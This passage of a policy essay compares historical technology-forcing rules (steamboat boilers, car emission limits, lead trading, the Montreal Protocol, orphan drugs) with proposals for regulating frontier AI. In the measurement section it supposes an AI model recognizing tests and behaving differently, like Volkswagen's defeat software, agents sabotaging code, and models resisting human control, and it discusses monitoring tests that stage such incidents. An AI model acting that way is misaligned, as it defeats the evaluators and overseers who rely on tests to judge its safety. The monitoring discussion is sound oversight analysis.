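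A count of incidents involving AI agents would have the same weakness as side-effect reports, because a company can report only what it notices. If one company monitors all its agents and finds 50 incidents, and another monitors a tenth of them and finds 10, the second looks safer but probably had about twice as many. Companies would have a reason to monitor less. A law could counter this by requiring them to publish how much of their agents' work they monitor, and by having outside testers stage incidents to see what fraction each company catches. If a company caught half of the staged incidents, its reported count would be doubled before it was compared with another company's.

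## Standards that require technology not yet available

Under disclosure rules, investors, customers and politicians have to push a company toward safer technology. A government can instead set the result it wants and a deadline for reaching it. A rule that existing technology cannot meet is called a technology-forcing standard, and it works only if someone invents the missing technology. Congress set one for car exhaust in 1970. It had learned from steamboats more than a century earlier that a safety rule achieves little if the law doesn't say how to check compliance.

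### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat owners competed on speed, and their boilers often exploded. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle*, which held the record from Cincinnati to St. Louis, blew up at once, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, explains why the law did so little. District judges, who knew no more about boilers than Congress did, appointed the inspectors. They could not appoint anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, which ruled out many of the people who understood them. The law required inspectors to ensure that boilers were safe without defining "safe", and required "suitable" lifeboats without giving a number. When the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson in July 1852, killing at least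 70 people, it had about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats, which an inspector had presumably approved.

Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later. It listed the materials that builders could use for boilers, required particular safety devices, and made pilots and engineers prove their competence to get a license. Inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding. With these rules, inspectors in different ports could judge a boiler the same way.

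The article says the 1852 law undoubtedly made steamboats safer, but gives no accident rates. Local officials still ran the inspections, and some were lax or corrupt. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to investigate accidents.

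Builders already knew how to make a safe boiler, so none of these laws forced anyone to invent one. The Clean Air Act, however, set standards that existing technology could not meet.

### Ninety percent in five years

In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that people would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. That December, Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides 90 percent by 1976. Lawmakers knew that the technology did not exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls. A carmaker could owe up to $10,000 for each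 car that failed, nearly three times the price of a typical new one. A company selling 4 million cars a year, roughly General Motors' volume in 1975, could have owed $40 billion, more than its total sales.

Ford's Lee Iacocca had warned that the bill could stop car production after 1974. General Motors later told the EPA that fitting converters to all its 1975 models might halt its entire output. The law allowed the head of the EPA to suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the agency's hearings and technical assessments from 1972 to 1975 to decide whether to do so. The EPA had to develop its own expertise on engines, because otherwise it would have had only the carmakers' word for what was possible.

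The EPA refused carmakers' first requests for a one-year delay in 1972. Honda then demonstrated an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which considerably weakened the American carmakers' case, although Honda's cars were small. In 1973 a federal appeals court told the EPA to reconsider, and the agency granted the delay. But it also set temporary limits, stricter in California, and carmakers put catalytic converters on about 85 percent of new cars for 1975.

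In these first converters, hot exhaust passed over platinum and palladium, which helped carbon monoxide and unburned fuel combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead in gasoline coats the metals and ruins them, so cars with converters needed unleaded gasoline. The EPA required larger gas stations to sell it from July 1974, and *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes the agency's rules requiring drivers of those cars to use it.

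Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove, because the converter has to take oxygen away from them. A "three-way" converter can treat all three pollutants, but only if the engine takes in close to 14.7 pounds of air per pound of fuel. Volvo kept to this ratio in 1977 models sold in California by using an oxygen sensor in the exhaust to adjust the mixture continuously. Other carmakers followed, and Equitable Growth (2016) traces how emission rules helped lead to computer-controlled engines.

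By then Congress and the EPA had postponed the final limits several times. Congress rewrote the schedule in 1977 and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams a mile to 1.0.

| Pollutant | Limit meant to achieve the 90% cut, in grams a mile | Original deadline (model year) | Model year when this limit took effect nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with some waivers |
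| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, in stages |

Carmakers missed every deadline, but within about a decade they had made new cars far cleaner, which few customers would have paid for without the rules. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, compared patents on emission controls with the history of the rules from 1970 to 1998. They found that carmakers and parts suppliers both responded with more advanced technology. Patent counts don't measure pollution, and there was no similar American car industry without the rules for comparison. Still, the patents and the installation of converters just as the limits took effect are strong evidence that the law had a considerable influence.

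A forcing standard from the same period did much worse. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the emission limits with the Department of Transportation's attempt, begun in 1969, to make carmakers protect passengers automatically in a crash, which in practice meant air bags. They argue that the way officials carry out a forcing policy strongly affects which technology appears and how far it spreads. The department wanted the protection in front seats by July 1973. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the department could demand technology that was not yet ready. But it set the requirement aside because the rule described the crash-test dummy so loosely that two laboratories might have disagreed about whether the same car passed. Political resistance then delayed the requirement for many more years, and air bags became compulsory in all new cars only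 with the 1998 models.

### Why companies can gain by failing together

In the 1973 ruling on car exhaust, *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, the judges openly acknowledged that the law's threat was weak. In theory, the EPA could shut down the car industry if Ford, General Motors and Chrysler all missed the deadline. The judges wrote that it would undoubtedly never do so, because about one American job in seven depended on cars. If every company fails, a government may not dare to punish any of them, and the companies know this in advance.

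Suppose three carmakers are each deciding whether to spend 20 on inventing a converter. If one succeeds and the government enforces the standard, the inventor can charge each of the other two 30 for the technology. If nobody succeeds, the government postpones the deadline and nobody loses anything. When p is the chance of enforcement once a converter exists, inventing it pays if

p × 60 > 20,

which means that p must be above one third. An outside supplier could sell to all three carmakers and collect 90, so it would go ahead if p were above 22 percent. But if the carmakers agree to share their patents free of charge, the 60 becomes zero. None of them would then gain by inventing the converter, even if enforcement were certain.

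Under an agreement dating from 1955, American carmakers shared patents on pollution controls without royalties. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them for conspiring to delay the technology, and they settled that year without admitting wrongdoing.

California had already shown that independent suppliers could disrupt this arrangement, because they have no car sales to protect and therefore have strong reason to prove the carmakers wrong. A 1960 state law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved two devices. The carmakers said they could not fit any before their 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and within months the carmakers announced that they could put their own on 1966 models.

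The court in *International Harvester* worried that postponing a deadline at the last minute would penalize whichever company had done the most to comply, because its cars would cost more than those of its slower rivals. A company that expects this penalty will be slow to comply with the next standard.

A smaller penalty can be more believable than a ruinous one. In 1977 Congress allowed makers of heavy truck engines to sell engines that miss certain standards if they pay a fee on each one, which is meant to cancel the advantage of not complying. In 2012 the EPA let Navistar do this for a fee of just under $2,000 per engine. Mack Trucks and other competitors that had met the standard sued, and a court threw out the EPA's rule because the agency had not first asked for public comment. Companies that have paid to comply have a strong interest in making the government enforce the standard against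 the rest.

### Trading lead credits

A standard can also cost some companies much more than others. The EPA dealt with this problem when it reduced the lead in the gasoline that older cars still used. Refiners added lead to stop engines from knocking, and large modern refineries could usually replace it more cheaply than small old ones.

From late 1982 the EPA required refineries to average no more than 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, but they could trade with each other to reach that average. If one refinery made 100 million gallons with 0.9 grams in each, it was 20 million grams under the limit. It could sell that amount as credits to a refinery that had made 100 million gallons with 1.3 grams in each. The EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986, and it let refineries save credits earned in 1985 and use them until the end of 1987.

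Kerr and Newell (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, tracked when American refineries installed isomerization equipment between 1971 and 1995. This equipment rearranges fuel molecules so that gasoline needs less lead. Refineries adopted it faster as lead limits tightened. When refineries could trade lead credits, adoption also shifted toward those that could cut lead cheaply, because they could sell credits, while refineries with high costs could buy credits and wait. The industry could therefore reach the same average lead level at lower cost. Because the limits changed during the trading years, Kerr and Newell had to use statistical methods to separate the effect of trading from that of tighter limits. Their study covers the spread of known equipment rather than the invention of something new.

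Trading works well for lead in gasoline because a gram cut at one refinery offsets a gram added at another. AI developers could hardly trade catastrophic risk this way, because a very safe model at one company would not undo a disaster caused by another company's model.

### Hazard levels and conditional promises

The AI proposals closest to technology forcing would sort models into levels by how dangerous they are and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal that circulated in November without a named author, borrows this idea from nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. The four biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the germs it handles.

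Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with national laboratories and with defense, intelligence and health agencies to write a similar scale for AI within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Teams of federal examiners inside the leading companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its hazard level. China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, is also working on grading AI risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which it published, has an appendix of grading principles.

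At its lower levels, a scale like this would mostly spread safeguards that some companies already use. It would force companies to develop new technology only at the level where no adequate safeguard exists. Engineers know how to build a laboratory with sealed suits and filtered air for studying Ebola, but nobody knows how to build the equivalent for a model that might resist human control. The government would have to stop such a model or accept a weaker safeguard, and the American proposal does not specify which. It gives examiners full access to models but no explicit power to halt one, and its penalties cover only AI for military and intelligence work.

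Companies have made similar promises voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which describe capability thresholds, or abilities that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around such thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a promise is in effect a forcing standard that the company sets for itself, and the deadline is when a model gains the ability. If that happens before the safeguard exists, the company has to withhold the model, develop the safeguard or break its promise.

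A company can also change its promise. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points to a footnote in a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or came close to passing, a threshold without adequate ones. OpenAI's policy from the same year allowed something similar. Such a clause is defensible for a single company, because in Gan's model a company achieves little by slowing down alone. But if every company has one, the first to pass a threshold without adequate safeguards allows all the others to lower theirs. AI companies could then fail together by following their published policies, without the secret understanding the carmakers needed.

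### A target, a supplier and a penalty

A technology-forcing standard needs a target that officials can measure, someone who will profit from meeting it, and a penalty that companies believe the government will impose. Frontier AI partly meets each of these conditions, but the gaps matter most for the worst risks.

Measurement is the biggest gap. An inspector could put a car on rollers, collect its exhaust and measure the pollution in grams per mile. No comparable test exists for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework in June. In a provision-by-provision critique of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objected that metrics for loss of control and methods to evaluate it did not yet exist. Six months for an official hazard scale therefore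 looks optimistic. If Congress ordered developers to make their models 90 percent less misaligned, it would repeat the mistake of the 1838 law that demanded "safe" boilers.

Even an accurate meter can give misleading results if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognized the official test and fully controlled emissions only then. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by attaching portable meters to cars in ordinary driving. An AI model might also recognize a test and behave differently during it, even if no engineer intended this, and there is no comparable instrument for measuring a model's goals.

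Some protections around a model are easier to measure. A regulator could require a company's monitoring to catch at least 99 percent of the incidents that outside testers stage, such as an AI agent's attempt to sabotage code. Catching every one of about 300 varied incidents would be strong evidence that the monitoring meets this standard. Officials could raise the target every year and keep the test incidents secret. A similar standard could cover theft, with hired hackers trying to copy the model's weights. These tests would measure how well a company contains a badly behaved model, not how well it makes the model behave. They would provide little evidence about attacks nobody had thought to stage, but they would give inventors a definite goal.

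Suppliers are likely to respond if they expect such rules to last. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005), a study of equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from power-plant smoke, found that regulation, and even the anticipation of it, stimulated invention more than public research spending did. Security and monitoring firms could sell to every AI developer, much as converter makers sold to every carmaker. Outsiders would find it harder to invent better ways to train models, because they would need access to unreleased models and to developers' training methods. For now, most potential inventors work for the companies that the rule would restrict. The first developer to invent a method that met the standard might still profit by licensing it, or by selling a model while its rivals could not.

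Companies would be less likely to believe in the penalty if many of them failed at once. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A government could block one developer's model fairly easily while customers switched to another's. Blocking every leading American model at once would be much harder, especially if officials feared that China would pull ahead.

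The threat to refuse permission is more believable for AI than it was for cars in one way. A developer that cannot release its new model can keep selling the old one, so refusal would cost much less than closing a car factory. If every developer missed a target, a regulator could also set a temporary limit, as the EPA did in 1973, that still required the best safeguards available. That limit would have to cover use inside the company as well as release. Otherwise, a developer waiting for permission to sell a dangerous model could use it to help build the next one.

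## Phasing out a technology across borders

A government that blocks a dangerous AI model at home cannot stop a developer abroad from building one. Opponents of strict rules therefore argue that such rules would let rivals, especially China, take the lead. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) also had foreign rivals, but governments phased out these chemicals almost everywhere through a treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

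CFCs are cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up unchanged to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

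A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country that gave them up alone would pay the full cost but get only a small part of the benefit. The cost looked high. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American equipment worth more than $128 billion relied on CFCs in 1987, and industries uniformly argued that they had no acceptable alternative.

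### How the treaty worked

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) originally required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Because the treaty limited both production and consumption, a country could not comply by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so exporters had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

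Members could tighten this schedule as the science advanced. Panels of experts reported on the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the cost and availability of alternatives. If members then agreed to cut a listed chemical faster, the change bound all of them after six months without further ratification. Adding a chemical to the list took a formal amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. By 1992 members had replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out in rich countries by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses. Dutch and American researchers later estimated that skin cancer would have doubled by 2100 under the 1987 limits, but that the increase would peak at about 10 percent under the 1992 schedule.

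The treaty also limited trade with countries that stayed out. The original clause, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, banned members from importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. A later ban covered imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members also had to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They decided against this in 1993, after experts advised that finding the traces would cost far more than it was worth. A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

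Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply, but very few besides Mexico joined at first. India and China said they would join only if they received financial help. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of complying. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million for India and China's accession. Membership then grew rapidly.

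### When staying out stops paying

The economist Scott Barrett has modeled how a trade ban can change a country's choice. Suppose eleven identical countries are each deciding whether to give up CFCs. Each country that does so brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. Keeping CFCs is worth 5 to the country that keeps them. A ban on trade between members and non-members costs each side 1 for every pair of countries it separates. If z of the other ten countries have joined, the eleventh gets

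joining: 2(z + 1) − (10 − z)

staying out: 2z + 5 − z.

The last term in each line is the cost of the ban. The formulas follow Barrett's 2016 model, as summarized in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021). The numbers are illustrative.

| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
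|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | −8 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 15 |

Without a ban on trade with non-members, each country's payoff is 3 higher if it stays out, whatever the others do. All of them therefore stay out and get 5, although each would get 22 if all joined. With the ban, an outsider loses another trading partner each time a country joins, so joining becomes the better choice once seven others have joined. Once every country has joined, the ban blocks no trade, because there are no outsiders left.

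However, the ban on trade with non-members hurts the first countries to join, because most of the world is still outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after countries with at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) tested a similar rule in laboratory games. When any one player could make trade conditional on cooperation, groups tried this more often but were less likely to get everyone to cooperate. Groups did better overall when the condition took effect only if enough players voted for it.

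South Korea's decision to join the treaty in 1992 fits the model well. It could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, because its factories supplied 52 percent of domestic consumption in 1990, up from 36 percent a year earlier. But it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and staying out of the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. The prospect of money and new technology also encouraged it to join, and the OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of these incentives.

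A threat to block trade works only if other countries believe it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was believable because CFC production would otherwise have moved to non-members, which gave members their own reasons to carry it out. By his account, members never had to block trade.

Barrett contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But it also had to agree to its next target, so it could escape the penalty by insisting on a looser one. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 percent above its target, and the government had given up on meeting it.

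### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had long opposed limits on them. CFC manufacturers began to look for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much, and the new Reagan administration was hostile to regulation. In October 1986, DuPont announced that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. In March 1988, it promised to stop making CFCs.

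New science is one explanation. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in March 1988 scientists attributed it to CFCs. The attribution fits the timing of DuPont's promise but not of its 1986 announcement, which came while the cause was still in dispute. By then, though, the hole had made regulation look much more likely. DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to an American law, which would have raised its costs but not those of its European competitors.

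A more cynical explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from selling the substitutes. Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make their replacements, and that the treaty created a market for the new chemicals while phasing out the old ones. In 1989 DuPont forecast that related chemicals would replace 39 percent of CFC use by 2000, and that recycling and unrelated technologies would replace most of the rest. If those chemicals sold for two to five times the price of CFCs, they would bring in between 0.8 and 2 times the old revenue.

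But hardly anyone would pay several times as much for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale. DuPont could profit from its advantage only if governments restricted CFCs, so the commercial explanation depends on the regulatory one. The prospect of regulation made the company's chemical expertise a reason to accept the end of CFCs rather than to defend them.

### Patents before and after the treaty

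If the industry already had substitutes, the treaty only formalized a change that was under way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes.

Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the numbers were flat. After 1987 the average substitute appeared in almost 30 more patents and about 13 more articles a year. Research on the substitutes might have grown for other reasons, so Dugoua compared them with chemicals that American law lists as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses these pollutants in similar ways, but they have nothing to do with ozone. Dugoua excluded three of them that companies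 had proposed as CFC substitutes. Dugoua also used software to sort the vocabulary of the patents and articles into topics, so that the comparison could adjust for differences in how industry used the chemicals.

By this comparison, the treaty increased patents on substitutes by about 400 percent and articles about them by about 500 percent. Dugoua's second method used a weighted mix of the other chemicals to estimate what would have happened to the substitutes without the treaty. It gave much smaller increases, 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles. Because both methods found an increase but differed widely on the amount, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

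The timing counts against the idea that companies had kept finished substitutes secret. If they had, we would expect a rush of patents as soon as governments signed the treaty. Instead, patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Chemists had known about most of the substitutes for decades, but companies still had to test them for toxicity, make them cheaply in bulk, and redesign equipment to use them.

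Customers alarmed by the ozone hole are unlikely to have driven the research, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that do not go into consumer products. The treaty's effect is harder to separate from the effect of the science, because the ozone hole also led companies to expect regulation. Dugoua's results are good evidence that companies respond when they expect binding limits, and somewhat weaker evidence that the limits had to come from a treaty.

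The results also help explain why governments could agree to much deeper cuts in 1992 than in 1987. Dugoua argues that the modest first limits led companies to do research, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and made stricter limits easier to negotiate. A treaty can start this process with a small requirement, provided companies believe it is binding.

### What the replacements did

Within a decade, production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066. The decline was uneven at first, because developing countries still had time to comply. China's use of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994 while American use fell to almost nothing. The different deadlines also encouraged smuggling, since CFCs were still legal in some countries after others had banned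 them.

The first replacements included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not harm ozone, but like CFCs they are powerful greenhouse gases. As with bisphenol S, companies had replaced a harmful chemical with a close relative that caused another problem. In this case, members could respond through the existing treaty. They sped up the phase-out of HCFCs in 2007, and in 2016 they agreed to phase down HFCs under the Kigali Amendment.

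Even with these replacements, the treaty helped the climate, because CFCs themselves trap so much heat. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the treaty had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

Kyoto's attempt to pay for cuts in HFCs went badly. Factories that make one common HCFC refrigerant also produce an HFC as waste, and rich countries could earn credit toward their targets by paying factories in poorer countries to destroy it. A factory could earn almost twice as much from these credits as from selling the refrigerant, so it had a reason to make more refrigerant just to have more waste to destroy. The Montreal fund avoided this by paying only the agreed extra cost of switching.

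### Rules that spread through a large market

One large market can also change foreign companies' conduct without a treaty. American and Asian chemical companies that want to sell in the EU have to supply the safety data that REACH requires. *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance* (Pasquier, 2022) finds that REACH became the standard that international chemical companies follow in practice. It also served as a model for laws in countries including China, South Korea and Turkey.

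Pasquier attributes this partly to the size of the EU market and the EU's ability to keep unregistered products out. Leaving the market was also costly for companies. Success was still uncertain because the United States led a diplomatic campaign to stop REACH before it took effect. European officials spent years answering objections at the World Trade Organization.

Some scholars expect companies that already meet strict rules abroad to then lobby for the same rules at home, so that domestic competitors have to meet them too. American chemical exporters do not seem to have done this. Their industry eventually supported reform of the American law, but the 2016 amendments contain no general duty to supply data before selling a chemical. If exporters had pushed hard for a version of REACH, the amendments would probably look more like it. Exporters had little to gain, because many of their domestic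 competitors were exporters too. They would also have needed new files for their own less widely sold chemicals.

Data requirements spread across borders more easily than restrictions do, because a company can use the same study everywhere but can stop selling a solvent in Germany and keep selling it in Texas. The same probably applies to AI. If the EU requires a developer to test a model for help with biological weapons, the results are just as informative about the version sold in America. But if the EU requires a costly safeguard, the developer can use it only in Europe or keep the model out of Europe. In 2024, for example, Meta declined to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models to people and companies based in the EU. Rules about how a company trains a model or protects it from theft are harder to confine to one market, because the developer usually trains the model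 once.

### Restraint and the race with China

In the table, a country that gives up CFCs alone is worse off, so the objection about rivals is sound when one country acts without the others. It applies most strongly to a limit on how capable a country's models may be, much less to a short review before release, and hardly at all to security rules, since security that stops thieves from copying a model also stops China from copying it. Whether an international agreement could overcome the objection depends on how closely AI resembles CFCs in the respects that made the Montreal Protocol work.

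The CFC industry was concentrated, and so is frontier AI. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models. Even fewer companies can make the advanced chips these models need. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that most proposals for an AI treaty rely on compute for this reason, and because officials can detect, measure and withhold it.

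The lack of substitutes is a much bigger difficulty. Refrigerator owners lost little when another gas replaced CFCs. With AI, customers are often paying for the dangerous ability itself, such as finding flaws in software, and developers do not yet have a version that helps only defenders. A treaty could more easily phase out particular practices, such as publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability, because most customers could use a closed model instead.

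Governments could also check compliance with the Montreal Protocol fairly well, because production and trade left records and CFCs show up in air samples. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Air samples can't reveal AI training. A government might find a large data center from its power use, but it would still need access to know whether the chips were training a forbidden model or serving customers.

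A compute limit would also need frequent revision. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals that would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, including one that would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 exceeded all of these figures in 2024, and anyone can still download it. Some researchers think the limits would need updating every couple of months as algorithms improve. A treaty couldn't keep up if each change needed ratification, so the Montreal Protocol's six-month adjustments are one of its most useful features for AI.

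Military value may be the most important difference between CFCs and frontier AI. CFCs had little, and even so the phase-out made an exception for solid rocket motors. An AI model that can break into foreign networks is valuable to any army or intelligence agency. Suppose staying out is worth 20 to a country instead of 5. If all ten other countries have joined, it gets 30 by staying out and 22 by joining, so the trade ban is no longer enough to make it join. The ban would have to reduce its payoff by more than 1.8 for each lost partner, instead of 1. The temptation to stay out could also grow as others join, because a country that keeps developing the technology alone gets further ahead.

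### The levers that exist

Control over chips is the strongest existing lever. Chinese developers had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, without importing them. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this overseas access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

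If that estimate is right, the United States can put a country outside an agreement at a serious disadvantage. But South Korea could escape the Montreal trade ban by joining the treaty or meeting its limits, whereas under the chip rule a Chinese company cannot get chips by testing its models more carefully. The rule may slow China down, which partly answers the objection about rivals, but it gives Chinese developers no reason to be safer and a strong reason to get chips elsewhere.

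The voluntary agreements have the opposite weakness. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and a company that stays out loses at most some goodwill.

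Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The ozone negotiations show that a framework can lead to limits. A 1985 convention contained no limits on CFCs, but it set procedures for negotiating them, and governments agreed on the first limits two and a half years later. However, the ozone hole added urgency, and the United States was among the countries pressing for controls.

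China's plans are evidence against the assumption that it would race ahead whatever other countries did. On November 3 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026). Neither commits China to any limit, and a government can regulate chatbots strictly while leaving its military's AI development unrestricted. If China or the United States were willing to let foreign inspectors into its data centers, that would be much stronger evidence.

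One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues cover comes closer to the Montreal design. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body certify countries whose AI oversight meets a common standard. Certified countries could then refuse to sell advanced chips to the others and refuse to import goods made with their AI. The import ban would probably fail because a car designed with a forbidden model looks like any other car. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning imports of goods made with CFCs for the same reason. The chip ban is more practical, and unlike the current American rule, it would let a country regain access by making its AI safer.

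## Paying for research the market neglects

Trade bans and other restrictions can make companies abandon a harmful product, but they give nobody a reason to develop a vaccine for children whose parents cannot pay for it. Even an invention that everyone wants may earn its maker only a small fraction of its value. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, noted in August 2026 that the capacity to make three billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40.

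Governments and charities can make up some of the difference with push funding or pull funding. Push funding, such as grants and tax credits, pays for research effort in advance. Pull funding, such as prizes and promises to buy a future product, pays only for a specified result.

Pull funding is most useful when researchers know more about their chances than the funder does. Suppose ten teams each need 40 for a project. Five have a 20 percent chance of success and five have a 2 percent chance, but only the teams know which are which. Grants to all ten would cost 400 and produce 1.1 successes on average, or about 364 per success. If the funder instead offers 250 for each success, a strong team expects to receive 50 for work that costs 40, so it goes ahead. A weak team expects only 5 and stays out. The funder then pays 250 per success instead of about 364.

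However, the teams have to find the 40 themselves, which a university laboratory may be unable to do, and they have to trust the funder to pay years later. The funder also has to describe the result before anyone has produced it, whereas a grant can support a scientist who doesn't yet know what to look for.

### Drugs for rare diseases

A clinical trial costs roughly as much for a disease with 10,000 patients as for one with 10 million, so drug companies long neglected rare diseases. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered companies both kinds of funding. The push was a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, which Congress cut to a quarter in 2017. The pull was seven years of exclusivity, during which the FDA may not approve the same drug from another company for the same disease.

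At first a company had to show that it could not expect to recover its costs from American sales. Few companies responded, and in 1984 Congress extended the law to any disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients. That rule is much easier to apply, but it rewards drugs that would have made money anyway.

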